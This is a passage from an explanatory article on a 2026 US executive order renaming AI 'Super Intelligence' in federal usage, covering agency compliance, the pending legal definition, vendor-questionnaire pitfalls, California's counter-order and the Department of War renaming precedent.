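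Neither OMB nor OPM appears to have published government-wide guidance on the order by early December, though OMB could have settled the question of titles in a page and OPM could have told agencies what to do about job descriptions. OPM issued a memo on AI in August, a month before the order. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reported that the memo dealt with using AI to help evaluate job applicants, so it doesn't help with wording.

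Without central guidance, agencies have made different choices. The Justice Department extended the new term to court filings "when appropriate", while the State Department exempted legal language. The Energy Department told staff they could leave published pages alone, but NASA rewrote some of its own. All are reasonable readings of the order, and OMB could still choose between them.

### The legal definition due on 28 November

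The order also gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose legislation defining Super Intelligence in federal law. Dickey wrote that the proposal must also address possible changes to the references to AI in existing statutes, along with any further executive action. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reported that this includes whether the new definition should replace the current one.

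There is no public sign that Kratsios met the 28 November deadline, and no draft appears to have been public by 6 December. But he only had to send the proposal to the president, so he may have delivered it on time without anyone outside the White House knowing. Giella, writing on 6 December, still gave the September definition as the order's meaning of SI, which fits either a missed deadline or an unpublished draft.

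If Kratsios did miss the deadline, outsiders can't do much about it. Trump's earlier AI orders, which Counsel Stack reprints, all include a clause saying that they create no rights anyone can enforce in court against the government. The new order presumably has the same clause.

The simplest proposal would put "Super Intelligence" into section 9401(3), keep the rest of the definition, and specify that references to "artificial intelligence" in other laws now mean SI. Congress often includes a similar provision when it renames an agency. The drafting would still need care because some laws, like the one on the State Department's chief AI officer, define the term differently.

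Reserving "Super Intelligence" for the most capable systems would fit the ordinary meaning of the words better, but it would be much more disruptive. Congress would have to decide whether each reference to AI in existing law should cover all AI systems or only the most capable ones. Wiley's lawyers listed some of the laws that might need changes, including the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the CHIPS and Science Act, and the laws that authorize AI research at the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation.

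Wiley's lawyers also guessed that the proposal would build on Kratsios's September speech to the Security Council, but its definition of SI seems unlikely to. By their summary, he talked about AI policy on economic growth, model testing, cybersecurity and law enforcement, which doesn't help much in deciding whether a spam filter counts as SI.

Any definition could also clash with a bill that uses "superintelligence" in roughly the older sense. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would ban any AI system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the ban could get up to 20 years in prison. The bill has its own definition, so the order's terminology wouldn't extend the ban to ordinary software such as spam filters.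 But if Congress passed both proposals, the government would be promoting "Super Intelligence" while imprisoning people for violating a ban on "Artificial Superintelligence", and a legislator could reasonably want the two names to be less alike.

### What companies have to keep track of

Wiley's lawyers warned that federal wording may come to differ from the terms in state laws, international industry standards and companies' compliance programs. Dickey, who had raised a similar problem, thought the practical question was how to manage both vocabularies, not whether to change every reference to AI.

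One of her examples is the vendor questionnaire, a form that a customer sends to a supplier to ask about its products. Suppose an agency asks a software company to list every product that contains "SI". An employee who has never heard of the order thinks this means superintelligence and writes "none". The company has unintentionally given the government a wrong answer, because several of its products use machine learning.

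A company can avoid this by adding a line to its internal policy saying that "SI" in a federal document means AI as defined in section 9401(3), unless the document says otherwise. It shouldn't treat "SI" as another word for AI everywhere, because a state law may define AI differently. Even before the order, federal law had at least two definitions of AI, and lawyers had to check which one applied. Now they also have to check what "SI" means, and they would have to check again if there were a new legal definition.

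International standards are slower to change because people from many countries write them. A company that sells abroad will still need "AI" in its certificates and manuals, whatever term it uses with the US government.

### California, Congress and the promised ban

California Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, signed his own order on 30 September, a day after Trump. Giella reported that it tells state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government", and described this as directly contradicting Trump's order. Newsom's order is a rebuke, but the two don't conflict legally, because Trump's binds only federal agencies and Newsom's only California's.

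They could still complicate some paperwork. If a California university hospital gets a federal grant for "SI" that reads scans, a state health official writing about the same project will have to call it AI. A joint report would need a footnote explaining the two terms, or an agreement dividing the chapters between federal and state writers.

Representative Ted Lieu posted on 1 December that he could "guarantee" that Congress would not adopt "SI" from next year, though he made an exception for the most advanced models. He can't guarantee how other members will vote, but his prediction is fairly safe because existing statutes will keep the term "artificial intelligence" unless Congress changes them, which would take a majority in both chambers.

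New bills also use the old name. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in early December on a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Its sponsors are two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, so the old name isn't just a Democratic protest. The same newsletter called the president's new body by its name, the "SI Force".

In a 27 October post, Trump promised that he would be "officially BANNING" the old term "in short order". Inside the Suits pointed out that the September order already directs agencies to stop using it, so the promise seems to mean a further step. But the post doesn't name any document that would impose the ban. EconoTimes noted that the pledge leaves open whether the ban would extend beyond the federal government.

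A month later, on 29 November, Sputnik's *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026) reported a still broader claim by Trump, that the whole country would have to use the term. It added that he had criticized the Fox News journalist Shannon Bream the day before for saying "artificial intelligence". That was the day the legal definition was due. Sputnik is Russian state media and its report is very short, so it is weak evidence of exactly what he said. In any case, the First Amendment would almost certainly stop the government from forcing journalists or private companies to use the term.

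The government can put pressure on news organizations in other ways. In February 2025 the White House restricted the Associated Press's access to the president because the AP kept writing "Gulf of Mexico" after Trump renamed it the Gulf of America. A newspaper that depends on access to the White House might take the talk of a ban seriously even if no court would enforce one.

Technology companies have more to gain from adopting the new term. Stanciuc reported that Trump posted two pages of the order showing his signature beside those of six industry leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. The signatures don't oblige their companies to use the term. Michael Dell, who didn't sign, used it in the heading of a product post the next day. Musk wrote "Super Intelligence (fka AI)" on X two days after that. "Fka" stands for "formerly known as", so a federal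 agency that copied his wording would arguably break the order.

### Comparison with the Department of War

The closest precedent is Trump's September 2025 order renaming the Defense Department. It also left the statutes unchanged and asked for proposals within 60 days on how to make the change permanent. More than a year later, the legal name is still the Department of Defense.

Congress could have adopted the new name in the annual defense act it passed in December 2025 but did not. The following month, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the renaming would cost from about $10 million to $125 million, depending on how thoroughly and quickly the department carried it out. *Newsweek* has reported a "legal blow" to the new name. Giella listed the renaming among the precedents for the confusion over SI.

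The 2025 order was milder in one way, because it let officials use both names. The 2026 order requires them to use the new name and not acknowledge the old one. Renaming a technology is also riskier than renaming a department. There is only one Defense Department, so a company that signs a contract with the "Department of War" knows who has to pay it. But "artificial intelligence" is a category, and its definition determines which systems a law or contract covers.
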